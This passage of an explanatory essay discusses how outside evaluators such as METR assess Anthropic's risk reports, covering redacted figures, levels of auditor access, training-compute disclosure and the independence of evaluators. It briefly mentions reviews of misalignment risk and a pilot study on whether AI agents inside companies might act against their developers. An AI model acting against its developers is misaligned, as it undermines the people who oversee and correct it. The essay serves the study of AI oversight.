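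Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

Other evidence suggests that keeping figures private can affect even the headline finding of a risk assessment. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version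 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but it mattered because Anthropic chose to mention a factor of two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version could easily have missed how close the judgment was.

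METR answered the questions it had set itself, though only with wide ranges, so it is too strong to conclude that the missing figures left those questions unanswered. In this case, only a few people outside the company could examine the evidence, so everyone else had to decide whether to believe them.

### Degrees of access

The claim that outsiders lack the figures also depends on which outsiders we mean. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access:

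- **Black-box access** lets auditors send a model inputs and read its outputs.
- **White-box access** covers the model's parameters and internal calculations. It lets auditors fine-tune the model, study how it works and attack it more effectively. They could also simply count the parameters.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as its methods, code, data and internal test results. Training compute and the constants of a scaling law would belong here.

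Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret an audit without knowing it. When they wrote, most audits of leading models relied on black-box access, and evaluators have made a lot of progress since then.

To review Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal review and sample data from alignment tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto this later review but made no redactions.

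NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. The highest tier adds access close to an employee's. Six METR employees have this access, along with office space and company computers.

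Even Anthropic's most trusted evaluators may not see a model's architecture. Anthropic may regard the number of parameters and experts as part of that architecture, so these evaluators might learn how much compute a model took without learning its size. Compute is the more useful figure for most of the questions above. European officials, however, can demand both figures under the AI Act.

Academics, journalists and most other outsiders still have only black-box access to closed models. For them, the second premise is simply true.

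### Do evaluators need size when they can test?

Parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size, and o3 became much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. This limitation doesn't matter to someone comparing Models A and B, who already knows that they are equally capable and wants to know what it took to build them.

A better objection is that evaluators with limited time should spend it on tests. A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 supports this. According to Parv Mahajan, Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on nearly every automated benchmark, yet Anthropic judged it probably less dangerous in biology because it was a generally worse model. Anthropic also cited weaker work by an early version of Opus 5 on one long biological task. It did not have time to run studies of how much the model helps people.

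Mahajan agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but called its reasoning deeply flawed. More reinforcement learning on biology could have made Opus better than Mythos in that field, even if Opus was worse in others. The missing studies might have resolved the disagreement, but publishing the two models' sizes wouldn't have.

Secrecy has also mattered little in some assessments of present risks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

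Tests can only measure models that already exist, and they become less informative as scores approach 100%. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Two models that both score 98% could differ greatly in ability, and their compute would then be a useful hint that the tests were too easy to tell them apart.

### Publishing the figures or confiding them

McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is a serious objection to publishing everything METR saw. It is a much weaker objection to publishing the total compute used for a model that is already on sale, because that figure would reveal a budget but not the methods.

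Developers can compromise by sharing information with evaluators confidentially. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls compute and training information too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and proposes giving evaluators deep access instead. Evaluators can then publish conclusions that depend on secret numbers without revealing the numbers. For example, METR's finding about training compute ruled out an important explanation without disclosing how much compute Anthropic had used.

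In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing conclusions without the evidence behind them isn't enough. She works at METR but was giving her own views. Outside scientists may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, she says, but as far as possible they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. She adds that published evidence lets other companies copy good safety practices and makes it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. She accepts that protecting trade secrets will always require some redactions.

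Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which creates a risk that they will choose friendly evaluators. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

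Developers could reduce the need for trust by publishing compute ratios. For instance, Anthropic could state that one model took three times as much training compute as its predecessor, without giving either total. Outsiders could then check whether training compute had grown faster, and METR could confirm the ratios. Similar ratios for experimental compute would help settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR, although competitors would learn more about Anthropic's research strategy.

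Confidential access also covers only what the developer agrees to show. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.
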